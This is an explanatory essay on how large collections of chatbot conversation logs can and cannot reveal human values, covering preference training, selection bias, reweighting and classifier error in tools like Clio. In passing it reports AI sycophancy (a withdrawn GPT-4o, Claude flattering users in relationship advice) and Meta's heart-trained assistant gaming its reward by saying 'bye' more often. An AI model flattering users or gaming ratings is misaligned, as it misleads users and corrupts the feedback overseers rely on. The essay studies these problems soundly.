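# What large numbers of human–AI relationships can show about human values

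## The question, the data and the terms

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. By July 2025 the best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had about 700 million weekly users, who sent it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A small share of such exchanges are intimate, meaning that a person confides in the chatbot, asks it for personal guidance or comfort, or treats it as a friend or partner. These exchanges happen both in general-purpose assistants and in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which are built for an ongoing relationship with an AI character. The company that runs the chatbot usually keeps the text. The stored text, with any ratings and usage data attached, is called a conversation record, or log, and researchers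 have begun to treat logs as evidence about what people value.

Irene, an invented user, is thirty-four, lives alone and works in a hospital laboratory. Every night she talks to a general-purpose assistant for about forty minutes, about work, her sister, and whether to move back to the town where she grew up. She gives most of its answers a thumbs-up. In a survey, she says she would rather have more friends. Her nightly conversations and ratings are consistent with three different accounts of her values. She may value the assistant's company. She may value being heard without judgment, whoever or whatever is listening. Or she may care about friendship more than almost anything else and have nobody to call at ten at night.

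### How human judgments enter training

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value, so it needs some account of what that is. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that predicting text well does not make a model useful or safe. Developers therefore need another standard for judging which continuations are good, and much of that standard has come from people's judgments of answers.

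The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the preference model (also called a reward model), to predict the picks. It gives each answer a score, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the usual link between scores and choices:

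P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers score the same, the model predicts an even split. If one leads by one point, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scores rank answers and indicate how consistently people are expected to prefer one to another, but they don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them in place of people, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

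Companies now combine human feedback with other signals. OpenAI wrote *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people. It lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like an answer. Developers also train models on synthetic examples written from a specification of how the model should behave, though human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

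Ratings like Irene's can enter training directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, whose users can leave a heart on an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. It trained a model on a million examples to predict which answers would earn a heart, then trained the assistant on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kind of conversation Irene has every night. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.72%.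 People tend to leave a heart as they end a chat, so hearts partly measured the warmth of a farewell, and the assistant had learned to end chats.

Records also influence training less directly, when developers study how people use a model and then decide what to change. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's assistant, was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic built artificial scenarios from the ways people had pushed back in such conversations, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written constitution. The next model's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half as high, although Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from the new data. Users supplied the situations in this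 case and the company supplied the standard, whereas users supplied both in the case of Meta's hearts.

### Preferences and values

Alignment papers often don't distinguish what people prefer from what they value. Smart and colleagues read 94 of them and found that 79% never said what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences in place of values. The 79% is uncertain because pairs of annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined the term. The sample also started from four highly cited papers, so it describes the mainstream of the field up to 2024. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls using preferences in place of values the preferentist approach. It objects that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values, roughly what a person means by calling an act loyal or cruel, which no ranking of options conveys.

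A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another at a particular time. For example, last Tuesday at ten, Irene preferred talking to the assistant over watching television. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many situations. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as "trans-situational goals" that guide a life. If Irene values loyalty, it should show in how she judges her sister, what she does when a colleague is in trouble, and her hesitation about moving. Establishing that takes more than one evening of conversation. Two hundred might suffice if she talks about enough different things.

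Preferences come in several kinds, depending on how others learn of them. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. The idea comes from economics, and Smart and colleagues trace the use of comparison data in training back to it. Irene's nightly habit reveals a preference for the assistant over whatever else she could have done at that hour. Each thumbs-up shows only that an answer pleased her enough to tap a button. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and in the survey Irene said she wanted more friends. Her habit and her survey answer need not conflict, because she answered the survey with a different life in mind, while at ten o'clock she chooses among the things she can do that evening.

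A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after adequate information, time and thought. Suppose Irene could look back over a year of her evenings, learn how people with similar habits had fared, and take a few weeks to think. She might keep the forty minutes, or cut them to ten and join a choir. Logs don't contain that judgment, though they may include hints, such as a remark that she ought to call an old friend. Ratings are a poor substitute for the judgment. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a person's beliefs or taking over their moral judgments and decisions. In data from users who had sent feedback, these conversations got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case their approval could survive reflection.

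### What the records contain

How much a researcher can learn about Irene depends on where the record comes from. The company that runs her assistant holds the most: her messages, their times, her ratings, and an account that links her conversations from night to night. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used such records. It ran automated classifiers, which are language models instructed to sort conversations into categories, over more than 3 million conversations. It also linked 4,076 survey responses to the respondents' accounts and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. A study designed this way could compare Irene's wish for more friends with how she actually spends her evenings.

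Outside researchers rarely get this much access. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three external research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each, but they saw only categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question to the classifier was hard to catch. Companies restrict their own analyses too. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew 131,484 emotionally motivated conversations from a pool of about 4.5 million and did not connect them by user. A company can therefore hold a full year of Irene's conversations and still publish findings that treat them as unrelated.

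Public datasets have the opposite strengths. The best known is WildChat, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and asking users twice to agree to collection and publication (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). It had grown to about 4.8 million conversations by July 2025, of which about 3.2 million remain in the public release after a filter for toxic content (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026). Arena Human Preference 140K pairs conversations with users' explicit judgments of competing models. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that people had made public on five platforms. Anyone can check a claim about these datasets against the conversations themselves, but the datasets are poor for following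 the same person over time. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation in it, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), so a person like Irene would most likely appear only once.

Karnam and colleagues used data donation, in which people hand over their own records for research. They paid 300 ChatGPT users to request their histories under the European Union's data protection law and pass them on. The files included the messages, their times and the model that answered, and donors could add a list of the answers they had rated. This produced 138,231 conversations from people who had been active for an average of 714 days. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses a larger donated set of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Chat histories from companion apps are harder to obtain. *The Rise of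 AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active users of Character.AI and obtained chat histories from 237 of them, about one in five. Donation gives outside researchers the fullest view they can get of a single life, but it requires the person's agreement, and people with the most intimate logs may be the least willing to share them.

Screenshots posted on forums are the least informative source. The poster picks one exchange, often a striking one, and leaves out the ordinary conversations around it and the ratings. Forums also include the poster's own account of the relationship, other people's replies, and sometimes a series of posts by one person over a long period. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses this kind of posting history from social media to estimate how companion chatbots affect their users' well-being.

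### The case for using them

A large sample matters here because intimate conversations are uncommon and the most informative ones are even rarer. Something that happens in one conversation in a thousand would appear about once in a sample of a thousand, but about 1,500 times in the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed. With that many cases, researchers can begin to distinguish different kinds of reliance.

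The speech is also largely unprompted. Survey designers decide in advance which values to list, whereas Irene brings up her sister because her sister is on her mind. Yun and colleagues argue that ordinary chat should carry traces of values, because values are bound up with feelings and actions and people tell chatbots about both. They had 20 people text a chatbot over about a month, then had a language model use each person's chats to answer a 57-item values questionnaire as that person. Its answers matched the participants' own moderately well, though it overweighted self-direction and underweighted tradition. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) adds that five of the 20 preferred the inferred profile to the one from their own answers, and that one of them realised she had misread questions the model had interpreted correctly. The researchers recruited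 the participants, all in their twenties, through their own networks and paid them to chat, so the talk was less spontaneous than Irene's. Even so, the result is direct evidence that small talk carries information about values, and that a questionnaire is a fallible way to check what a model infers from it.

Some subjects rarely come up in interviews. Karnam and colleagues cite evidence that people under-report in surveys what they think will look bad. Anthropic found that people asked Claude about credit card debt, immigration and medication doses, and some said they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. Donated logs have a further advantage, since users typed their messages before any researcher asked for them. WildChat's users, by contrast, knew from the start that strangers might read their conversations, and may have held back.

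The topics people discuss with AI also change over time. Among the donors in Karnam and colleagues' study, health topics grew by 33% and mental-health topics by 19% between the period of an early ChatGPT model and that of GPT-4o. A single survey would not show this change. People's enjoyment of an AI system can change too. In a four-week trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that AI which behaves as if it wanted a personal bond had a strong appeal at first, which then faded. Irene's ratings from her first week and from her thirtieth may therefore be evidence of different things, and a dated log lets researchers separate them.

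### Four claims

A researcher with Irene's log and a few million others might be trying to establish any of four things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. What people do with AI. Irene talks to an assistant for forty minutes a night, mostly about work and family.
2. What these users want at the time. At ten in the evening she wants this conversation, and she likes most of the answers.
3. What they would endorse on reflection. Knowing what the habit brings her and what it displaces, she would keep it, or she would not.
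4. What people in general value. Something learned from Irene and other users also holds for people who never confide in a machine.

A researcher who wants to describe use has to sort conversations accurately and sample them fairly. To say what Irene wants, the researcher also has to know what else she could have done with the evening. Learning her considered judgment takes evidence from outside the log, because she may never have formed one. A claim about people in general assumes that users resemble everyone else and that months of talking to an assistant have not altered the values under study. The difference between these claims matters most in training. Meta's engineers needed only a good guess at what users want in the moment to collect 28% more hearts. They would have needed to know what someone like Irene endorses on reflection to say that the resulting assistant was better for her.

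## Who is in the records and who is missing

Irene's sister has never used a chatbot. When something worries her she rings a friend, so the only trace of her in the records is what Irene types about her. Irene is in the records because she took up AI, chose an assistant whose maker keeps the text, confided in it, came back for months and tapped the thumbs-up. Most people don't do all of these things. If their values differ from those of the people who do, a claim about people in general that rests on the records will be wrong, an error statisticians call a selection effect.

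### Who takes up AI, and which product

Young people's use of AI varies widely by country. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that almost 40% of the young Brazilians use AI every day, as do about 35% of the Japanese and Italians. In the United States, Canada and Britain only 20% do, and nearly half had used it a few times at most in the past month. Other things being equal, a worldwide sample of chats would overrepresent young Brazilians and underrepresent young Britons.

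Age matters too. Before their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults about their past use of AI. The odds that someone had turned to it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so a 64-year-old's odds were a little over half those of Irene, who is thirty years younger. Heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely as others to have used it this way, so researchers who study intimate conversations are mostly studying people who also use AI a lot for other things.

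The product people choose also affects which conversations end up in the records, because each product attracts some kinds and discourages others. Among the UK respondents, 68% said they had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and 5% said they had used products built for companionship, so Irene's choice of an ordinary assistant is the common one. Anthropic found romantic or sexual role-play in fewer than 0.1% of Claude conversations, and attributes the low figure to training that discourages it. People who want an AI lover will probably use another product, so the figure is evidence about Anthropic's rules as much as about people's wishes. Claude is also open only to adults, so its logs should not include the 15-year-olds in Gallup's survey.

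People talk differently to the same product depending on whether they type or speak. Phang and colleagues searched 398,707 text and voice conversations with ChatGPT for signs of emotional involvement, such as expressions of affection or requests for support. Most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. They analysed only conversations in English, so people who confide in other languages are missing from the results.

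### How common confiding is

Anthropic classed 2.9% of its 4.5 million conversations as affective. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their UK respondents had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support within a year. Both figures could be true of the same population, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people.

Anthropic's 2.9% is a share of conversations, while Kirk and colleagues' 33% is a share of people. Anthropic's total included practical requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or summarising a report. Its definition was fairly strict, covering only personal exchanges with Claude driven by an emotional or psychological need, such as coaching, counselling, companionship or advice about other people. Before counting, the company removed writing tasks, including fictional dialogues, and role-play in which the user had sent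 fewer than four messages. Kirk and colleagues included anyone who had confided in an AI even once in the past twelve months. If everybody held the same number of conversations and a third of people sometimes confided, those people would need to confide in about one conversation in eleven to produce an overall rate of 2.9%.

| Source | Unit | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations | Adults on Claude's free and Pro plans | Personal exchange driven by an emotional or psychological need | 2.9% |
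| Anthropic | Conversations | The same | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Kirk and colleagues | People | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | People | The same | The same, daily | 4% |
| Gault, on Gallup | People | Aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gault, on Gallup | People | The same | Asked AI for advice | 68% |

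The two figures of 33% don't confirm each other because they measure different things. The UK question covered adults of all ages and included emotional support, whereas Gallup asked young people about companionship. Results in these surveys also depend heavily on wording, and Gallup's figure doubles when "companion" is replaced by "advice". Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey by the youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they have an AI companion. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers.

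Respondents also decide for themselves what a companion is. Gault reports that almost half of the young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of their Polish counterparts. Some of that gap may come from national differences in how people answer survey questions. People in the two countries may also have different relationships in mind when they tick the same box.

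Companies also define "affective use" differently. OpenAI's definition covers any use of AI that involves emotional engagement, which is looser than Anthropic's. Anthropic later reported that about 6% of Claude conversations in 2026 sought personal guidance, but that is a different category, so it is not evidence that the 2.9% had doubled.

The UK figure also has a selection effect. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid online studies. They matched their sample to the census on age, gender and race, but not on loneliness or comfort with computers. The respondents were also signing up for a study in which they would talk to an AI. The 33% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the UK as a whole.

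People who confide in AI differ from those who don't in ways that are relevant to values. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it for companionship. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI changes their social lives. Either way, if lonely people talk about friendship more than others do, or miss it more, their conversations will give researchers a distorted idea of how much friendship matters to everyone else.

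### A few people do most of the talking

A survey of people and a log of conversations differ most when some people use AI much more than others, and intimate use is very uneven. Among Kirk and colleagues' respondents, 4% turned to AI for company or support daily and 8% weekly. If daily means 365 times a year, weekly means 52, and the remaining 21% of respondents, who used it less often, did so three times a year, then four people in every hundred would account for 1,460 of roughly 1,940 sessions, or about three-quarters of the log.

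Phang and colleagues found the same concentration on ChatGPT. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with the model in real time, and they kept following everyone who had made the list. These heavy users showed every sign of emotional involvement more often than a random sample of voice users, and some signs more than twice as often. Even among the heavy users, a small share of people accounted for most of these signs. A typical person in the group of about 6,000 English speakers showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a handful of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

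An invented example shows how much this can distort a finding. Suppose an assistant has 950 light users, who each hold two conversations a month, and 50 heavy users like Irene, who each hold sixty. Suppose also that 20% of the light users and 80% of the heavy users would rather confide in AI than in a person.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
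| Conversations a month | 1,900 | 3,000 | 4,900 |
| People who prefer AI | 190 | 40 | 230 |
| Conversations those people hold | 380 | 2,400 | 2,780 |

23% of users prefer AI. A researcher who draws conversations at random and looks up each author's preference will instead get 2,780 out of 4,900, or about 57%, and might report that most users would rather confide in a machine. Drawing ten million conversations this way would make the 57% figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

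The size of the error follows from a simple identity:

share of conversations = share of users + Cov(n, p) / n̄

Here n is the number of conversations a person holds and n̄ is its average, which is 4.9 in the example. For each person, p is 1 if they prefer AI and 0 if they don't. Cov(n, p) is the covariance, which is positive when people who talk more are also likelier to prefer AI. In the example it is about 1.65, which, divided by n̄, adds 34 percentage points to the true 23%. If heavy and light users had the same preferences, the covariance would be zero and counting conversations would give the right answer, however uneven the use. A log can therefore be a fair sample for one question and a bad one for another. It might be fair for measuring whether people prefer short answers, but bad for measuring whether they would rather talk to a machine than to a friend, since that preference is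 probably part of why heavy users talk to AI so much.

### Who stays, who rates and who posts

People also drop out of the records over time. Suppose 100 people try a companion app. Half rate it 80 out of 100 and half rate it 40, for an average of 60. Six months later, 45 of the people who rated it 80 are still using it, but only 10 of those who rated it 40 are. Nobody has changed their mind, but the average among the remaining users is 73, and a company might wrongly conclude that the relationship deepens with time.

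Researchers who follow people over months often lose some of them. When Phang and colleagues looked for trends in emotional involvement, they included only heavy users with at least 14 separate days of use, about the top half of the group. People leave even when they are paid to stay. The OpenAI and MIT trial offered $100 for completing four weeks of daily chats, and 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the end and met its requirements. The UK trial kept a much larger share, 1,820 of 2,028. Researchers running a trial can count the people who leave, and Kirk and colleagues could check that no version of their AI had driven away more people than the others. A company's log doesn't show whether a user who stopped had joined a choir, grown bored or moved to a rival product.

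Ratings come from an even smaller group. On Meta's chatbot, users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Someone who taps thumbs-up on twenty answers in an evening produces as many ratings as average users at that rate would over 20,000 messages. A preference model trained on raw ratings would reflect that person's preferences far more than those of someone who reads the answer and closes the app. Optional surveys have the same weakness. Phang and colleagues invited people to answer questions through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, which could miss users of Advanced Voice Mode because it was at first available only in the mobile app. Of the 4,076 responses, only about 400 came from people who mostly spoke English and whose conversations the researchers could also analyse. The finding that people who call ChatGPT a friend show more emotional involvement in conversation rests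 on those 400.

Screenshots on forums are the most heavily selected records, because people post what strikes them. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is dramatic, such as a declaration of love or a chatbot urging somebody to leave a spouse. If people post one in ten of those and one in ten thousand of the ordinary ones, a million conversations will produce about 100 dramatic screenshots and 100 ordinary ones. Dramatic conversations would then make up half of the screenshots but only 0.1% of all conversations. A genuine screenshot can still show that something happens at all, which can be reason enough to look for it in a proper sample.

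Written accounts on forums have a similar gap. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of Reddit's AI companionship community, which suggests that people mostly come to emotional support from AI by accident, while using products such as ChatGPT for something else. This is plausible and fits the UK finding about heavy users. However, the community consists of people who kept using AI this way, and someone who told ChatGPT about a divorce, found the answer hollow and never did it again has little reason to join.

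### People who chose their listener

Selection also changes what a good rating means. Most people who confide in an AI have chosen to, and Shi and colleagues ran three studies with 1,951 participants to find out how much that choice matters. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Most chose the AI: 75.5% in Study 1, 69.6% in Study 2 and 63.2% in Study 3. The alternative to the AI was a stranger, and participants could not choose a friend. The researchers put little weight on the exact figures. They note that more people chose a human in another team's earlier experiment, which offered a single exchange instead of a conversation.

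People who chose the AI expected slightly more emotional support from a human than from the AI, but they also expected a human to judge them much more. Those who chose a human expected far more support from a stranger than from an AI, and no more judgment. Records of conversations with AI will therefore tend to over-represent people who expect others to judge them. If they often express relief at not being judged, that is good evidence about them but weak evidence about how much the rest of the population worries about judgment.

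Study 1 was only a survey. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human listener, regardless of which the participant had chosen, and told them which it was. The participant and listener then exchanged typed messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. The human listeners were other participants, and they got the same instruction as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

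Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also found their listener more empathetic, were more satisfied and were keener to continue. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy, enjoyment or wish to continue. Its advantage in satisfaction was significant only in the pooled data from the two studies.

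Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy and found no difference between replies to people who had chosen AI and replies to people who hadn't, so empathy in the replies doesn't explain why one group was more pleased than the other. Two conversations with equally warm replies could therefore have quite different ratings in a company's log, and the log wouldn't show which user had wanted a person. This matters for Irene, who may spend her evenings with the assistant because she values its company or because she has nobody to call. If most users in a log chose AI over an available human, their average rating will overstate how much everyone else would like AI support.

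After the conversation, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held whether people had first chosen an AI or a human.

Judging by the group sizes in the paper, the gap between the groups seems to come mostly from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again, not from people coming to prefer AI. In the human group, the share choosing AI fell from 62.2% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. In the AI group, the share was 67.7% beforehand and barely changed. The comparison is rough because the questions before and after were not identical. The belief ratings only partly fit this explanation. Participants who talked to a human found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected, but those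 who had originally chosen a human also got less emotional support than they had expected.

The design has weaknesses. The researchers moved participants to the AI group if no human partner turned up within three minutes. They also excluded about 23% of the people in human pairs, mostly because a partner dropped out or somebody sent too few messages, compared with 11% of those who talked to an AI. The results did not change much when the researchers included everyone who had completed a conversation, so the main finding probably holds. What people say they would choose next time is also weaker evidence than whom they actually turn to.

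A month-long trial by the same team also points to an effect of exposure. If the finding carries over to ordinary life, the conversations people have now partly determine who will appear in later records. Irene's sister may become a user if a product offers her an assistant on a bad evening, and Irene might stop using one after a few good conversations with strangers. Either would change who is in the data, and a researcher comparing one year's conversations with the next could mistake that for a shift in what people value.

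### What statistics can repair

Sampling people instead of conversations keeps heavy users from being overcounted. A researcher picks users at random and then takes one conversation from each, or averages each person's conversations before averaging across people. In the example of the 1,000 users, this gives the correct 23%. This method requires records that link conversations to accounts, which Anthropic's affective-use study lacked. Where researchers must ask permission to link them, the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

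The sampling period also affects the estimate. Suppose the researcher picks only from people who were active on one day. If the heavy users talk every day and the light users on two days out of thirty, the pool will include all 50 heavy users but only about 63 of the 950 light ones. The estimate will be about 46%, twice the true figure, even though the researcher has sampled people.

Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how much each conversation counts. If the researcher knows how many conversations each person had, she can weight each conversation by 1 divided by that person's total. Each of Irene's sixty conversations then counts for a sixtieth, each of a light user's two counts for a half, and the estimate returns to 23%. This makes the same correction as sampling by user, but after the conversations have been sampled.

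Survey researchers also use weights to make a sample resemble a population. If people over sixty are 30% of adults but 10% of the users in a log, each of them can count three times. That works only if older people who use the assistant resemble older people who don't, at least on the question under study. Researchers can match a sample to the census on age and gender, but the census doesn't record whether people expect to be judged, which was one of the two strongest predictors of choosing AI in Shi and colleagues' studies. A sample could match the country on age, gender and race and still consist largely of people who dread telling their troubles to another person.

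Bounds make no assumption about the missing people. They state the lowest and highest values the truth could take. Suppose that a fraction c of the population is in the records, and a fraction p of those people hold some preference. The share of the whole population that holds it must then lie between

c × p and c × p + (1 − c)

The lower bound is the share if none of the missing people hold the preference, and the upper bound is the share if all of them do. If c is 33%, the UK figure, and a perfect study of the people in the records finds that 80% prefer AI to a stranger for a difficult conversation, the share among all adults could be anywhere from 26% to 93%. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share of the population, here 67 points, and more conversations from people already in the records cannot narrow it.

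The upper bound falls to 80% if we assume that people who have never confided in an AI are, as a group, no keener on it than people who have. This assumption seems reasonable, but it might be wrong. Some people may have stayed away only because they never thought of trying it, and Shi and colleagues found that a single short conversation could raise people's opinion of AI's emotional support. We can't use the log to check the assumption, because it contains nobody who stayed away.

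These corrections only work for people who appear in the records. Sampling by user counts a light user as much as a heavy one, and weighting lets one 60-year-old represent others like him. But a researcher can't learn from either method what Irene's sister, who isn't in the records, would say about friendship or machines if asked.

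## How conversations are turned into measurements

Irene asks her AI assistant to help her word a message to her sister Marta, who has cancelled a visit. The assistant suggests putting less effort into the relationship for a while. Irene objects that Marta sat with their mother every night for a year, and that nobody gets to write her off. She then asks for a scene from a novel in which a woman boards a ship and never writes home. Before this conversation can count towards a finding about what people value, somebody has to turn it into a category or a number. Because there are millions of conversations, a language model usually does this.

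### One conversation through Clio

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to turn conversations into measurements (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). It combines language-model prompts with standard statistics to sort up to several million conversations into a few thousand named groups, which analysts can study without reading the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

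A run starts with a sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes picked conversations at random, and sometimes picked individual replies by Claude and kept the conversations those replies came from. The second method gives long conversations more weight, because a conversation with thirty replies is about ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with three.

An analyst who wants to study only some conversations can add a screener, a yes-or-no question that a small Claude model answers about each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for conversations related to American politics. For a study of intimate use, the question might be whether the user is seeking personal advice or emotional support, and the answer for Irene's conversation should be yes.

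Clio then extracts "facets", or attributes of the conversation. A simple program counts the turns, and a language model identifies the language, scores the conversation on a scale or assigns it to a category, and answers open questions such as what the user's overall request was. Open answers can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Irene, the model might write that the user wanted help wording a message to a sibling after a cancelled visit. This summary omits Marta's name, which is the first privacy safeguard. It also omits Irene's defence of Marta, because that wasn't a request, and may omit the scene at sea. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

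Next, a second kind of model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into clusters, placing each one in the cluster whose average is closest. Irene's conversation might end up among requests for help with difficult family messages. If the analyst had asked about the user's mood instead of the request, the same conversation might have been placed in a cluster about loneliness. The size of a cluster therefore depends partly on the question the analyst chose.

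A larger Claude model, also instructed to leave out private information, reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then names and describes the cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it would discard one containing only Irene's evening conversations. Another model then audits the cluster descriptions for private details, and Clio arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy. Anthropic omits these minimums and the audit when it uses Clio to investigate misuse, because it wants to trace individual accounts.

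To test these safeguards, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model grade 5,000 conversations on a five-point privacy scale. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. After the summary step the figure was about 1.5%, and no cluster description contained any such details. These figures rely on the model's grades, though it scored 98% on a separate test with known answers. Clio carries no formal privacy guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of output.

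Clio is good at sorting conversations into broad topics. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it assigned 94% to the right one of twenty topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. For topics such as drug manufacturing and academic cheating, it assigned 84% correctly. However, Claude wrote the test conversations to fit a topic, so they may have been easier to sort than Irene's, which moved from her sister to a novel without warning. Each topic also made up about a twentieth of the data on average, and many kinds of intimate conversation are far rarer than that.

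### Why rare categories are hard to count

The minimum cluster size hides some rare behaviour. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. In a run of 100,000 conversations, behaviour that occurs once in 5,000 would appear 20 times, too few for its own cluster. Clio would either discard those conversations or put them in a larger cluster with a different name. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it has serious consequences.

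A researcher who already knows what to look for can have a classifier check every conversation, but this causes a different problem. Suppose that in 0.5% of conversations the user treats the assistant as a romantic partner. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the conversations that belong in the category. Its specificity is 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of those that don't. In 100,000 conversations the results would be:

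| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the assistant as a partner | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Does not | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 1.445% of conversations as romantic, almost three times the true share, and only 31% of those it flags are romantic. This happens because there are 199 ordinary conversations for every romantic one, so wrongly flagging just 1% of the ordinary ones produces more false flags than correct ones.

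If the researcher knows the error rates, she can correct the total. The flagged share q comes from correct flags and false alarms:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Here p is the true share, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists use for medical screening tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00445 / 0.89, which is 0.5%.

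The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the true specificity is 99% but the researcher believes it is 99.5%, her corrected estimate will be 1.06%, about double the truth. If she believes it is 98.5%, the estimate will be negative. Small validation studies can't measure specificity this precisely. A classifier that made no mistakes on 200 hand-checked ordinary conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

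False alarms also make changes in behavior harder to measure. If romantic conversations doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.445% to 1.89%, an increase of less than a third. If the company replaced the classifier with one that raised slightly more false alarms, the flagged share could rise even though users behaved exactly as before.

The correction fixes the count but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. If the researcher then studies what the flagged users say about friendship, more than two-thirds of her material will come from conversations flagged by mistake. She could run a second check on the flagged ones. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 405 of the 450 correct flags and only about 10 of the 995 false ones. But two prompts to similar models will probably misclassify the same conversations, such as those in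 which a novelist drafts love letters, so having a person read a sample of the flags is a better check.

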